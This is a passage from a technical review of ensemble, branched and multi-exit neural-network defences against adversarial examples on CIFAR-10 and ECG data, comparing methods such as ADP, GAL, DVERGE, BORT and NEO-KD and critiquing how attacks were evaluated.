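Under an ℓ∞ budget, which most of the experiments use, the factor depends on how the gradients overlap. It is 1 if the members use separate pixels, as in the earlier two-member example. If every slope has the same size and two members agree in sign on half the pixels, the attacker changes only those pixels and needs twice the budget. Making each member more robust has no such limit, since doubling every margin doubles the required budget for any number of members.

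### ADP and the attacks that broke it

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that the combinations of weak defences it examined, including an ensemble of specialist classifiers, were hardly more resistant than their parts to an attacker who knew how they worked.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members together with a term called adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. It lets the members agree on the right label but pushes them to disagree about the wrong ones. For each training image, it removes the right label's probability from each member's output, scales what remains to length 1, and computes ED, the squared volume that the resulting vectors span. ED is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. The training loss is

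(sum of the members' cross-entropy losses) − α · H(F) − β · log ED

where F is the average of the members' probabilities and H is its entropy, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly over the labels.

With three members, ten classes and a probability of 0.7 on the right label, the loss is lowest when each member gives 0.1 to each of three wrong labels that the other members don't use. On a photograph of a dog, one member might give 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, another to plane, truck and cat, and the third to the remaining three labels. Pang and colleagues reasoned that an attack that pushes one member towards "cat" is then less likely to push the others there. But the penalty acts on the probabilities that members give to wrong labels on training images, and it doesn't directly move any decision boundary further from those images.

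They also proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term, because the members then put all their probability on the right label. The entropy term on its own works like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to give the wrong labels a small probability.

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks this way on CIFAR-10. Each network was slightly less accurate, with error rates of 9.3% to 9.9% instead of 8.3% to 8.7%, but the ensemble's error fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under white-box PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.6 brightness levels, the ensemble's accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. The entropy term alone raised accuracy to 43.2%, about four fifths of the gain, though Pang and colleagues note that it also made the networks more diverse.

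Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attacks in this test had stopped too early. PGD had taken ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so from the original image it could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went the same way. The results also looked too good. At a budget of 0.02, ADP kept 31.0% accuracy under iterated FGSM, while an adversarially trained ensemble kept 27.8%. They took the released weights of the strongest ADP ensemble and improved the attack one change at a time, always with a budget of 0.01:

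| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| The boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of these changes exploited anything specific to ADP. The ensemble had seemed robust because the attacks hadn't converged.

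In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles. In one, each member learned a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the system chose the class whose list of answers fitted best. Their attack cut its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%. The original results already suggested that the earlier attack was failing, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. That attack failed because of a numerically unstable calculation between the members' outputs and the loss, which Tramèr and colleagues removed.

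The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran ordinary PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%. As in the calculation above, a single step follows all the members' gradients together.

### Penalising similar gradients

ADP compares the members' outputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared their gradients instead. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, is

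GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) )

where the sum runs over every pair of members and gₐ and g_b are the pair's loss gradients with respect to the input. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth substitute for the maximum, so the penalty falls mostly on the most closely aligned pair. Kariyappa and Qureshi added half of GAL to the members' average cross-entropy loss. They trained on noisy copies of the images as well, to keep the gradients apart around each image and not only at it.

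The activation function also had to change. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is zero. This fills the gradients with zeros and makes the penalty less effective. A leaky ReLU avoids this by keeping a small slope for negative inputs.

GAL was meant to defend against outside attackers, and Kariyappa and Qureshi tested it with attacks computed on an ordinary ensemble of five networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, five ordinary ResNet-20 networks kept 8.6% accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, while five trained with GAL kept 50.0%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Tripling the budget reduced GAL's accuracy under attack to 11.7%.

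One of their ensembles mixed two ResNets of different depths with three plain convolutional networks. Without the GAL training penalty, this mixture kept only 10.6% accuracy under attack, little better than five networks of one design. GAL raised it to 42.4%. Mixing architectures alone therefore gave almost no protection, though the attacker's surrogate used the same mixture.

*TRS* (transferability reduced smooth training) adds two training penalties for each pair of members, because dissimilar gradients alone don't stop PGD. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. The second is the largest gradient norm found by searching within a small distance of the training image, much like the inner step of adversarial training. In the paper's own tests with eight white-box attacks, *TRS* beat ADP, GAL and another method, DVERGE, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

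### Separating the features that members rely on

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. The method finds which of these features one member of the ensemble uses and trains the other members to ignore them.

Suppose the method draws a photograph of a cat, x, and an unrelated photograph of a truck, x_s. For member i and a randomly chosen layer l, it searches for an image x′ that stays close to the truck but makes the layer respond as it does to the cat:

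x′ᵢ = the z that minimises ‖fᵢˡ(z) − fᵢˡ(x)‖², with no value of z more than ε from x_s

A person sees a truck in x′ᵢ, but member i sees something like a cat. The method then trains every other member j to call this image a truck, by minimising

Σ over i ≠ j of L_j(x′ᵢ, truck)

DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble in turn. Each member learns not to rely on the faint patterns that the others associate with a class such as "cat", so it has to find different ones. Adversarial training also teaches a network to resist misleading perturbations, but it generates them from the network being trained. A DVERGE member may keep its own non-robust features as long as the others don't share them, which is meant to preserve clean accuracy.

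Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with each method and measured transfer between the members with 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. Attacks that fooled one DVERGE member fooled another only 3% to 6% of the time. The rate was 60% to 70% between ADP members and more than 80% between two of the three GAL members.

Because ADP had failed, the DVERGE paper also tested its defence more thoroughly. It ran white-box PGD from five random starting points and found that taking 500 or 1,000 steps instead of 50 changed DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. For attacks transferred from surrogates, it used several surrogates and attack methods to make 30 attacked versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. It also trained surrogates with the same defence as the target, to imitate an attacker who knows the method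 but not the weights.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Outside attack, ordinary surrogates, 0.03 | Outside attack, surrogates with the same defence, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 members | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 members | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL, 3 members | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
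| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 77.2% | 73.2% | – | 69.1% | 48.2% |

Training three members with DVERGE almost eliminated transfer between them, but a white-box attack at the same budget reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. This is possible because the attacker can compute one perturbation against all the members together. Against outside attackers, DVERGE kept half its accuracy, but it lost about half of that when the attackers also trained their surrogates with DVERGE.

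Adding members helped at roughly the rate the calculation suggests. Three members kept 37.4% white-box accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Interpolating between the measured budgets gives about 0.016 as the budget at which eight members kept the same accuracy, which is about √(8/3) times as large. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes linear members and an ℓ2 budget. If the trend continued, though, the ensemble would need more than 40 members to match the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks at a budget of 0.03.

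Training as many as five members to fail on different inputs may not be possible. Yang and colleagues trained a five-member ensemble with a larger perturbation budget for the misleading images, and 79% of the attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth. They did not explain why.

Low transfer between members may not be the main reason that DVERGE helps. When Yang and colleagues raised the budget for the misleading images from 0.03 to 0.07 in a three-member ensemble, transfer between members fell from 8–10% to 3–6%, and accuracy under outside attack rose from 4.2% to 53.2%. That gain is far larger than one would expect from a drop of about five points in transfer.

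Another test varied the layer that supplied the features. Late layers led to lower transfer between members, while early layers made each member harder to fool. The early layers gave the better ensemble, with about 50% accuracy under outside attack, against 33% for the last block of layers. Part of DVERGE's benefit therefore seems to come from members learning to withstand perturbations in general, much as in adversarial training.

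### Sturdier members that are more alike

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) found in *LOTOS* that making ensemble members robust and making them diverse interfere with each other. This complicates the strategy of making each member robust first and adding diversity afterwards.

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so a small L limits how much any perturbation can change the output. The most a layer can amplify a change is called its spectral norm, and multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on L for the network. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by up to 1,024, but if training clips every spectral norm to 1, the layers can't amplify a change at all.

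Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly tight clipping. As clipping tightened, each member became more accurate under attack, but a larger share of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. They suggest that clipping leaves fewer ways to fit the training data, so the members learn more similar decision boundaries.

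They support this with an inequality. If both networks' losses are L-Lipschitz and an attack on network F changes the input by at most ε, then

| loss of F on the attacked input − loss of G on the attacked input | ≤ 2Lε + | loss of F on the clean input − loss of G on the clean input |

where all the losses are averages over inputs. Neither loss can move by more than Lε, so the gap between them can grow by at most 2Lε. With ε = 0.1 and a clean gap of 0.1, the gap under attack is at most 0.5 for L = 2 and at most 0.2 for L = 0.5. But a small gap only means that the attack affects both networks about equally. It could mean that the attack fools neither of them, so the experiment is better evidence for rising transfer than the inequality is.

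*TRS* seems to conclude the opposite, that smoother members share fewer attacks, but the two papers measure transfer differently. *TRS* measures it as a share of all inputs, while *LOTOS* measures it as a share of only the attacks that fooled the first network. Suppose an attack fools an ordinary member on 90% of images, and 40% of those attacks transfer to a second member. Both members are then wrong on 36% of images. If clipping reduces the 90% to 50% and raises the transfer rate to 60%, both are wrong on only 30%. Transfer has risen by *LOTOS*'s measure and fallen by *TRS*'s. The ensemble is safer, but by less than the improvement in its individual members would suggest.

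The remedy in *LOTOS*, layer-wise orthogonalisation, keeps the clipping and pushes matching layers of different members to amplify different directions. Let A and B be the same layer in two members, and let vᵢ and v′ᵢ be the directions that A and B amplify most, in order. The penalty for this pair of layers is

S = Σ (i = 1 to k) wᵢ · [ max(0, ‖A v′ᵢ‖ − τ) + max(0, ‖B vᵢ‖ − τ) ]

where the weights wᵢ favour the strongest directions and τ is the output length that goes unpunished. Each layer receives the other's favourite directions and pays if it amplifies them. Checking only a few directions is enough for convolutional layers, which keeps the extra computation small.

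The penalty is easiest to justify for the first layer, where both members receive the same pixels. Deeper layers receive each member's own features, and two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, as Wiedeman and Wang's MNIST networks did. In practice, the penalty still raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 points against black-box attacks, and adding it to earlier ensemble defences improved their robust accuracy by up to 10.7 points. It also works for members with different architectures.

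### Noise as a source of diversity

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks on images with different amounts of random noise to try to make them differ. Each network learns from a teacher network's probabilities, softened to a different degree for each. The system adds fresh noise to every input it classifies, then combines the networks' outputs by a weighted average or a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to those outputs.

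On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker succeeded 46.00% of the time against CEAR with weighted averaging, 96.56% against a single network trained on noisy images, and 60.10% against SWEEN, an earlier ensemble of such networks. Clean accuracy was 81.0%, 75.0% and 80.2%, respectively.

The fall in attack success from 96.56% to 46.00% exaggerates what CEAR adds. Sadig and colleagues used a white-box attack on the single network, but for the ensembles they computed each attack on one member and measured its success against the whole ensemble. An attacker with all the weights would attack the members together. SWEEN is the fairer comparison, and attacks succeeded 14 points less often against CEAR than against SWEEN. Varying the noise probably accounts for little of the gain, because attacks succeeded 48.31% of the time against a version of CEAR that trained all its members with the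 same amount of noise and used the geometric median.

CEAR also relies on obscuring gradients, as its designers say. They tested it with three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but left out Square Attack, the only one that needs no gradients and so can expose gradient masking. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for defences that contain randomness, would be a more demanding test.

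CEAR's certificates are firmer evidence, because they hold against any attacker within a stated distance. The method behind them, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least the chosen size.

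At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 37% for the single network, 46% for SWEEN, 49% for CEAR and 51% for the version with equal noise. Varying the noise helped only at larger radii. At a radius of 1 with σ = 1, CEAR reached 20%, SWEEN and the equal-noise version 16%, and the single network 11%.

These radii are small compared with those in the other experiments. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 0.009. Within that range, the ensemble improves robustness even against an attacker who knows everything about it, but most of the improvement comes simply from combining smoothed networks.

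### Diversity or adversarial training

Several of these papers combine their diversity term with adversarial training, so the effects of the two can be separated. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared GAL with ensemble adversarial training, which here trains the members on one-step attacks computed on a separate, fixed network. They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 against outside attacks at 0.03. Under the most damaging attack, adversarial training alone kept 65.9% accuracy and GAL alone kept 50.0%. Adversarial training also had higher clean accuracy, 87.9% against 84.0%. Using both gave 71.3% under attack and 84.7% on clean images, so adding GAL to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by about five points and lowered clean accuracy by about three.

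Pang and colleagues found that ADP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ensemble under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.02. They used the same short attacks that had overstated the robustness of ADP on its own, so the gain may not be real.

In an eight-member ensemble, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0%. At a perturbation size of 0.03, it raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 74.9% to 76.8% but lowered white-box accuracy from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, since members that use more of it for diverse non-robust features have less left for robust ones. On this evidence, diversity improves clean accuracy and slightly improves resistance to transferred attacks, but protection against an attacker who has the weights comes from adversarial training.

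A more recent method gives up the aim of making members fail separately. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, propose collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT, in which members concentrate on the images where their votes matter most. Suppose the ensemble has members a, b and c. If b and c disagree about an attacked image, the vote of a decides the outcome. When CEAT trains a, it therefore penalises the squared difference between a's outputs on the attacked image and the clean one, and multiplies the penalty by

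exp( μ · | p_b − p_c | )

where p_b and p_c are the probabilities that b and c give the right label. With μ = 5, the factor is 1 when b and c agree exactly and about 12 when one gives 0.8 and the other 0.3. A similar term applies to clean images. The perturbations come from attacks on the whole ensemble, so training follows the joint attack that had defeated the earlier methods.

Li and colleagues compared CEAT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using three ResNet-20 networks and a white-box budget of 0.031. They trained every method on adversarial examples, which is why ADP kept 36% accuracy under AutoAttack in this comparison, compared with 0% in the other tests.

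| Method, all with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| *TRS* | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |
| No added term | 85.51% | 56.36% | – |

The last row comes from a separate test in which Li and colleagues removed CEAT's extra terms one by one. Removing all of them leaves adversarial training against attacks on the whole ensemble. This beats every diversity method in the table under PGD, and CEAT's terms add about three points to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ADP, GAL and TRS, because their members shared one optimiser, while each member in the other methods had its own. But it provides no evidence that the diversity terms add white-box robustness to a well-trained ensemble.

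The details of adversarial training can matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues also adversarially trained three ResNet-20 networks, but reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.03. Both figures are about eight points below those in the last row, at almost the same perturbation budget.

Li and colleagues also tested an ensemble with mixed architectures. Replacing the three ResNet-20 networks with a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32 raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to 52.77%, while adding a fourth ResNet-20 instead raised it to 53.16%. The three architectures differ only in depth, so this is a weak test of architectural variety. Some other figures in the experiment look unreliable, since GAL and TRS each have the same five scores for the mixed ensemble as for the four-member one.

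Diversity does best against an outside attacker with a small perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.01, an ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept 85.2% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates, compared with 78.2% for eight adversarially trained members, mostly because DVERGE has higher clean accuracy. By 0.02 the two were almost level, at 76.0% and 76.9%. When the attacker's surrogates were also DVERGE ensembles, DVERGE's accuracy at 0.01 fell to 77.7%, which eliminated its lead.

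## Parallel branches inside one network

The members of an ensemble share only the input, so the developer has to train and store each one in full. In a branched network, the input first passes through a set of shared layers, and their output then goes to two or more branches that each produce an answer. The designer decides how many layers the branches share and how to combine their answers.

Many ordinary networks also contain parallel paths. Inception and ResNeXt, two convolutional designs, send the signal along several paths inside each block but merge them before the next block. No path classifies anything by itself, so an attacker can't fool one path and miss another. The multi-track surrogate does have branches in the sense used here, though its designers built it for attackers to use.

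Researchers have tried several kinds of branched network as defences. In most of them, attacks computed on one branch often fail to fool the others. The defences are much weaker against an attacker who has all the weights, and few experiments included attacks computed on a separate network.

### What shared layers do to an attack

Suppose two branches receive the same features from the shared layers, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of their losses with respect to those features. By the chain rule, the gradient of branch i's loss with respect to the image is

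∇ₓLᵢ = Jᵀ gᵢ

where J is the matrix of the shared layers' slopes, with one row per feature and one column per input value. The attacker changes the image, not the features, so the angle that matters is the one between Jᵀg₁ and Jᵀg₂.

Suppose a network has two input values, and its shared layers triple the first and leave the second unchanged. If g₁ is (1, 1) and g₂ is (1, −1), the two gradients are at right angles where the branches split. At the image they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.8. Fooling both branches then takes a budget only 5% larger than fooling one, compared with 41% larger if the gradients were at right angles at the image. Trained layers usually amplify some directions much more than others, so making the branches differ after the split may do little to separate the gradients that the attacker uses.

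Wiedeman and Wang tested the effect of shared layers with a dual-neck autoencoder, which they introduced alongside their decorrelated MNIST classifiers. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In the dual-neck version, a shared encoder partly compresses the image, two separate bottlenecks compress it further in parallel, and a shared decoder reconstructs an image from each result. One classifier then labels both reconstructions.

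To make the bottlenecks encode different information, they trained the autoencoder to minimise

E₁² + E₂² + λ · [ log(SS_total) − log(SS_res) ]

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two reconstructions, and the bracket is the correlation loss. To compute it, a linear regression predicts one bottleneck's features from the other's over a batch of images. SS_res is the squared error of that prediction, and SS_total is the total variation in the features. If the regression explains a share R² of the variation, the bracket equals −log(1 − R²). This is 4.7 when R² is 0.991 and 0.9 when R² is 0.605, the two R² values in the paper's illustration with pairs of classifiers. The regression would fit perfectly if there were more features than images, so the CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 1,250 images for bottlenecks of 448 values.

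Wiedeman and Wang then ran a white-box attack on both paths together. At every budget they tried, up to 0.15 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the dual-neck network protected more images than an ordinary autoencoder with one bottleneck. But they counted an image as correct if the classifier got either reconstruction right, and a deployed system would have to choose between the two answers without the true label. If each path were right half the time and their errors were independent, this scoring would give 75% accuracy, while picking one answer at random would give 50%. Scored separately, the paths did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder, and better at the larger budgets.

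The attack was also weaker than it could have been. It maximised the sum of the two squared classification losses, which Wiedeman and Wang chose to keep the attack from concentrating on one path. Squaring discourages concentration when the sum is minimised, as in training, but encourages it when the sum is maximised. If the two losses total 4, for example, the sum of their squares is 16 when all the loss is on one path and 8 when it is split evenly. Maximising whichever loss is smaller would have been a harder test.

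The most useful result for a designer is that, in this experiment, at least one path was more likely to survive an attack when the paths shared fewer layers. Each path through the autoencoder has six layers, and in the basic version only the middle two are separate. When Wiedeman and Wang separated four layers and then all six, the chance of survival on MNIST rose each time. They explain that a perturbation that does its damage in a shared layer reaches both paths. Making the bottlenecks wider or deeper did not reliably help. Sharing layers does save computation, since with all six layers separate the design is two autoencoders with a common classifier.

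They also suggest that a defender could counter outside attackers by training an ordinary network as a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate, then training the deployed network with a correlation loss against it.

### Attacking one network or all three

Wiedeman and Wang later applied the correlation loss to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The result is an ensemble of three separate networks, although they call it a network architecture. It is relevant here because their two tests, which used different attacks, show how much the results depend on which parts the attacker targets.

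In the first version, *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2022) reduces the computation needed for the loss by training the networks one after another and penalising each new one for features that correlate with those of the finished ones. This added about ten minutes to the six hours each network took to train. The paper also tests partitioning the input by frequency, where the first network receives the whole recording and each of the others receives a filtered copy with different frequencies.

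In an earlier version of their paper, Wiedeman and Wang computed their attacks on the first network alone and measured the accuracy of all three together. In the published version (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024), each step of the attack targets the next network in turn. The clean accuracies of the ensembles in the table below are identical to two decimal places in both versions, so the networks were probably the same and only the attack differed. The recordings come from a 2017 competition with four classes of heart rhythm, and the attack is PGD with a budget of 50 on the scale of the recordings.

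| Ensemble of three networks | Clean accuracy | Attack on the first network | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Partitioned by frequency | 86.8% | 32.1% | 2.6% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 58.2% | 53.3% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 60.1% | 58.6% |

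Decorrelation and partitioning together looked almost as good as adversarial training when the attack targeted one network, and they did not reduce clean accuracy. That test measured transfer between the parts. Under a white-box attack on all three networks, the combination's accuracy fell to a tenth of what it had been, while adversarial training lost only five points.

Decorrelation alone kept some of its benefit, with 15.1% accuracy against 2.8%, and it added five points to the accuracy of adversarial training. The benefit disappeared on a second set of recordings, which had twelve channels and nine classes. At a budget of 0.05, the ordinary ensemble kept 13.5% accuracy and the decorrelated one 13.3%.

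The published version puts more weight on another benefit, flagging attacked recordings. Networks that learn different features tend to disagree about an attacked recording, so a hospital could send recordings on which they disagree to a clinician. Wiedeman and Wang scored each ensemble by how often it was either right and confident or wrong and unconfident, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Under the attack on all three networks, this score was 67.7% for the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble and 17.5% for the ordinary one. But the attack only tried to raise the networks' errors. An attacker who knew about the check would also look for a perturbation that makes all three networks confidently give the same wrong answer, and the check would have to withstand that attack.

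### Four branches and a random choice

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, built a network with one shared convolutional layer and four branches, each a complete classifier of a standard type called WideResNet. Each input goes to one branch, chosen at random with equal probability. Their method, branch orthogonality adversarial training (BORT), combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes the branches apart.

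They train the branches one at a time and freeze the shared layer after the first. When they train branch k, they add the branch-orthogonal loss

L_BO = average over earlier branches j of | cos( hⱼ(x′), h_k(x′) ) |

where x′ is an attacked image and hⱼ(x′) is the output of branch j's first block. The loss is zero when the outputs are at right angles, but that doesn't require the branches to learn different things. If one branch stores a value in its first channel and another stores the same value in its second, the cosine is 0 although the two hold identical information. The correlation loss would catch this, because a linear regression predicts one branch's features perfectly from the other's.

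The results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 looked like a large advance. With their largest branches, Huang and colleagues reported 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about seven points above the best earlier result without extra training data. The smaller version shows how accuracy changed with the number of branches:

| Branches | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
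| 1 | 87.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 64.7% | 59.3% | 65.8% |

In the single-branch row, the attacks rank as usual, with the strongest leaving the lowest accuracy. In the four-branch row, AutoAttack reduces accuracy less than PGD and even less than one step of FGSM, which is a sign of gradient masking. Huang and colleagues intended something close to gradient masking. They argued that random routing can't be differentiated and so defeats white-box attacks based on optimisation, and they observed that PGD's steps on different branches may work against each other.

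An attacker can get round this by averaging the gradient over the branches before each step. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports the same problem with random ensembles. Standard PGD worked well when the members shared an architecture and had ordinary training, but could fail against more diverse members unless the attacker averaged over the random choice. AutoAttack was effective against those ensembles, and it has a version for random defences that averages in this way. The odd order of BORT's results suggests that Huang and colleagues ran the standard version.

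BORT's own transfer experiment, which measured every branch's accuracy under PGD attacks computed on each branch, gives a better estimate of its robustness. A branch kept 47.5% to 53.5% accuracy under its own attack and 62.4% to 68.0% under an attack on another branch. Attacks are therefore weaker on other branches, but the branches are adversarially trained, and adversarially trained networks already resist attacks computed on one another better than attacks computed on themselves.

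They also attacked the four branches with adversarial examples made on a separate network, which they had adversarially trained without the orthogonal loss. The branches kept 52.0%, 61.6%, 62.7% and 52.8% accuracy, so sending each input to a random branch would give 57.3% on average. The supposed white-box attack, 100-step PGD on the full system, left 59.3%. The transferred attack lowered accuracy more than the attack with access to all the weights, so the white-box figure is too high, and the AutoAttack figure is higher still.

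No attack on the random system can push its accuracy below the average of the branches' accuracies, each measured under the best attack on that branch. Using PGD's figures, that average is 51.3%, almost exactly the accuracy the single-branch network kept. The gain from four branches is therefore between zero and about five points, not the 14 points implied by the AutoAttack results. The orthogonal loss accounts for very little of this gain, since four branches without it kept 58.7% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under AutoAttack, both within a point of BORT.

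### Exits at different depths

In a multi-exit network, small classifiers, or exits, branch off the main path at several depths, so that a device short of time or power can take an early answer and stop. Each exit uses all the shared layers that the previous one does and a few more, and the last exit uses them all. If sharing layers helps attacks spread, attacks should transfer between these exits.

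*NEO-KD* (2023) measures this on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, in an adversarially trained network with seven exits. The researchers took images that all seven exits classified correctly and ran 50-step PGD against one exit at a time, with a budget of 8/255. An attack on the first exit fooled that exit on 81.6% of images, the second exit on 29.4% and the last on 12.9%. Averaged over all pairs, an attack fooled the exit it was computed on 77.2% of the time and any other exit 23.7% of the time. Attacks transferred mostly to nearby exits, which share the most layers.

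Self-distillation, a common way to train multi-exit networks, teaches every exit to copy the last one's answers. It usually improves accuracy on clean images, but here it raised attack transfer to other exits from 23.7% to 33.4% and lowered accuracy under attack. The exits already shared layers, and copying one teacher gave them more weaknesses in common.

NEO-KD replaces the single teacher with two training terms, on top of adversarial training:

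- Neighbour distillation pulls each exit's answer on an attacked image towards the average answer that it and the exits next to it give on the clean image. Every exit therefore has a slightly different teacher.
- Orthogonal distillation gives each exit its own set of wrong labels, much as ADP does for the members of an ensemble. The sets change at random in every pass through the training data.

The orthogonal term helped only when combined with the neighbour term. On CIFAR-10, under a white-box attack on the average loss of all the exits, accuracy averaged over three exits was 40.0% with adversarial training only, 41.0% with the neighbour term added, 39.0% with the orthogonal term added and 44.2% with both. On CIFAR-100, adding both terms raised accuracy from 18.1% to 22.8% under a similar attack with 100 steps. Clean accuracy hardly changed on the datasets for which it was reported. On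 Tiny-ImageNet, it was 48.5% without the terms and 49.0% with them.

The gain is easier to believe than BORT's because the attack used the gradients of every exit at each step and nothing in the network was random. The AutoAttack result adds little evidence. The adversarially trained baseline kept 38.0% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.1% under PGD, probably because the researchers adapted AutoAttack to accept only images that fool every exit at once.

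It is less clear that NEO-KD works by reducing transfer. On average, the share of attacks that fooled other exits fell from 23.7% to 20.1%, but the share that fooled the exit they were computed on fell further, from 77.2% to 60.8%. For every 100 attacks that fooled their own exit, about 31 fooled another exit without NEO-KD and about 33 with it. Self-distillation had raised that number to about 45. NEO-KD avoided the increase in transfer caused by a common teacher, but otherwise it seems to have made each exit harder to fool without making the exits more likely to fail on different images.

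### Combining many layers and resolutions

Any deep network can become a multi-exit network after training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) added a linear probe at each layer of a ResNet152 that classified CIFAR-10 images. Each probe is a linear classifier trained on that layer's activations while the rest of the network stays fixed. They then computed attacks on one probe at a time with a budget of 8/255.

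The accuracy of the attacked probe fell to zero, but attacks on early layers mainly harmed early layers, and the same was true of middle and late layers. When a standard attack on the network's final answer made it mistake a dog for a car, most of the intermediate layers still classified the image as a dog. This agrees with the finding that attacks weaken between distant exits, and it suggests that having the layers vote could help defend the network.

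Averaging the votes wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can make one layer so confident that it outweighs the rest. Another way to combine several answers is to use an ensemble of yes-or-no classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues had broken such ensembles, but *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) reports that, with changes to the architecture, they resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did. Adversarial training improved them further.

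Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, CrossMax, works on the scores that each layer gives each class. It subtracts from each layer's scores the highest score that layer gave, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest that any layer gave that class. Finally, it takes the middle score for each class, or the third highest when it combines layers of one network. Here is an invented example with three layers, one of which the attacker has captured:

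| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer C, under attack | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7 |
| CrossMax (middle score) | 0 | −1 | −4 |

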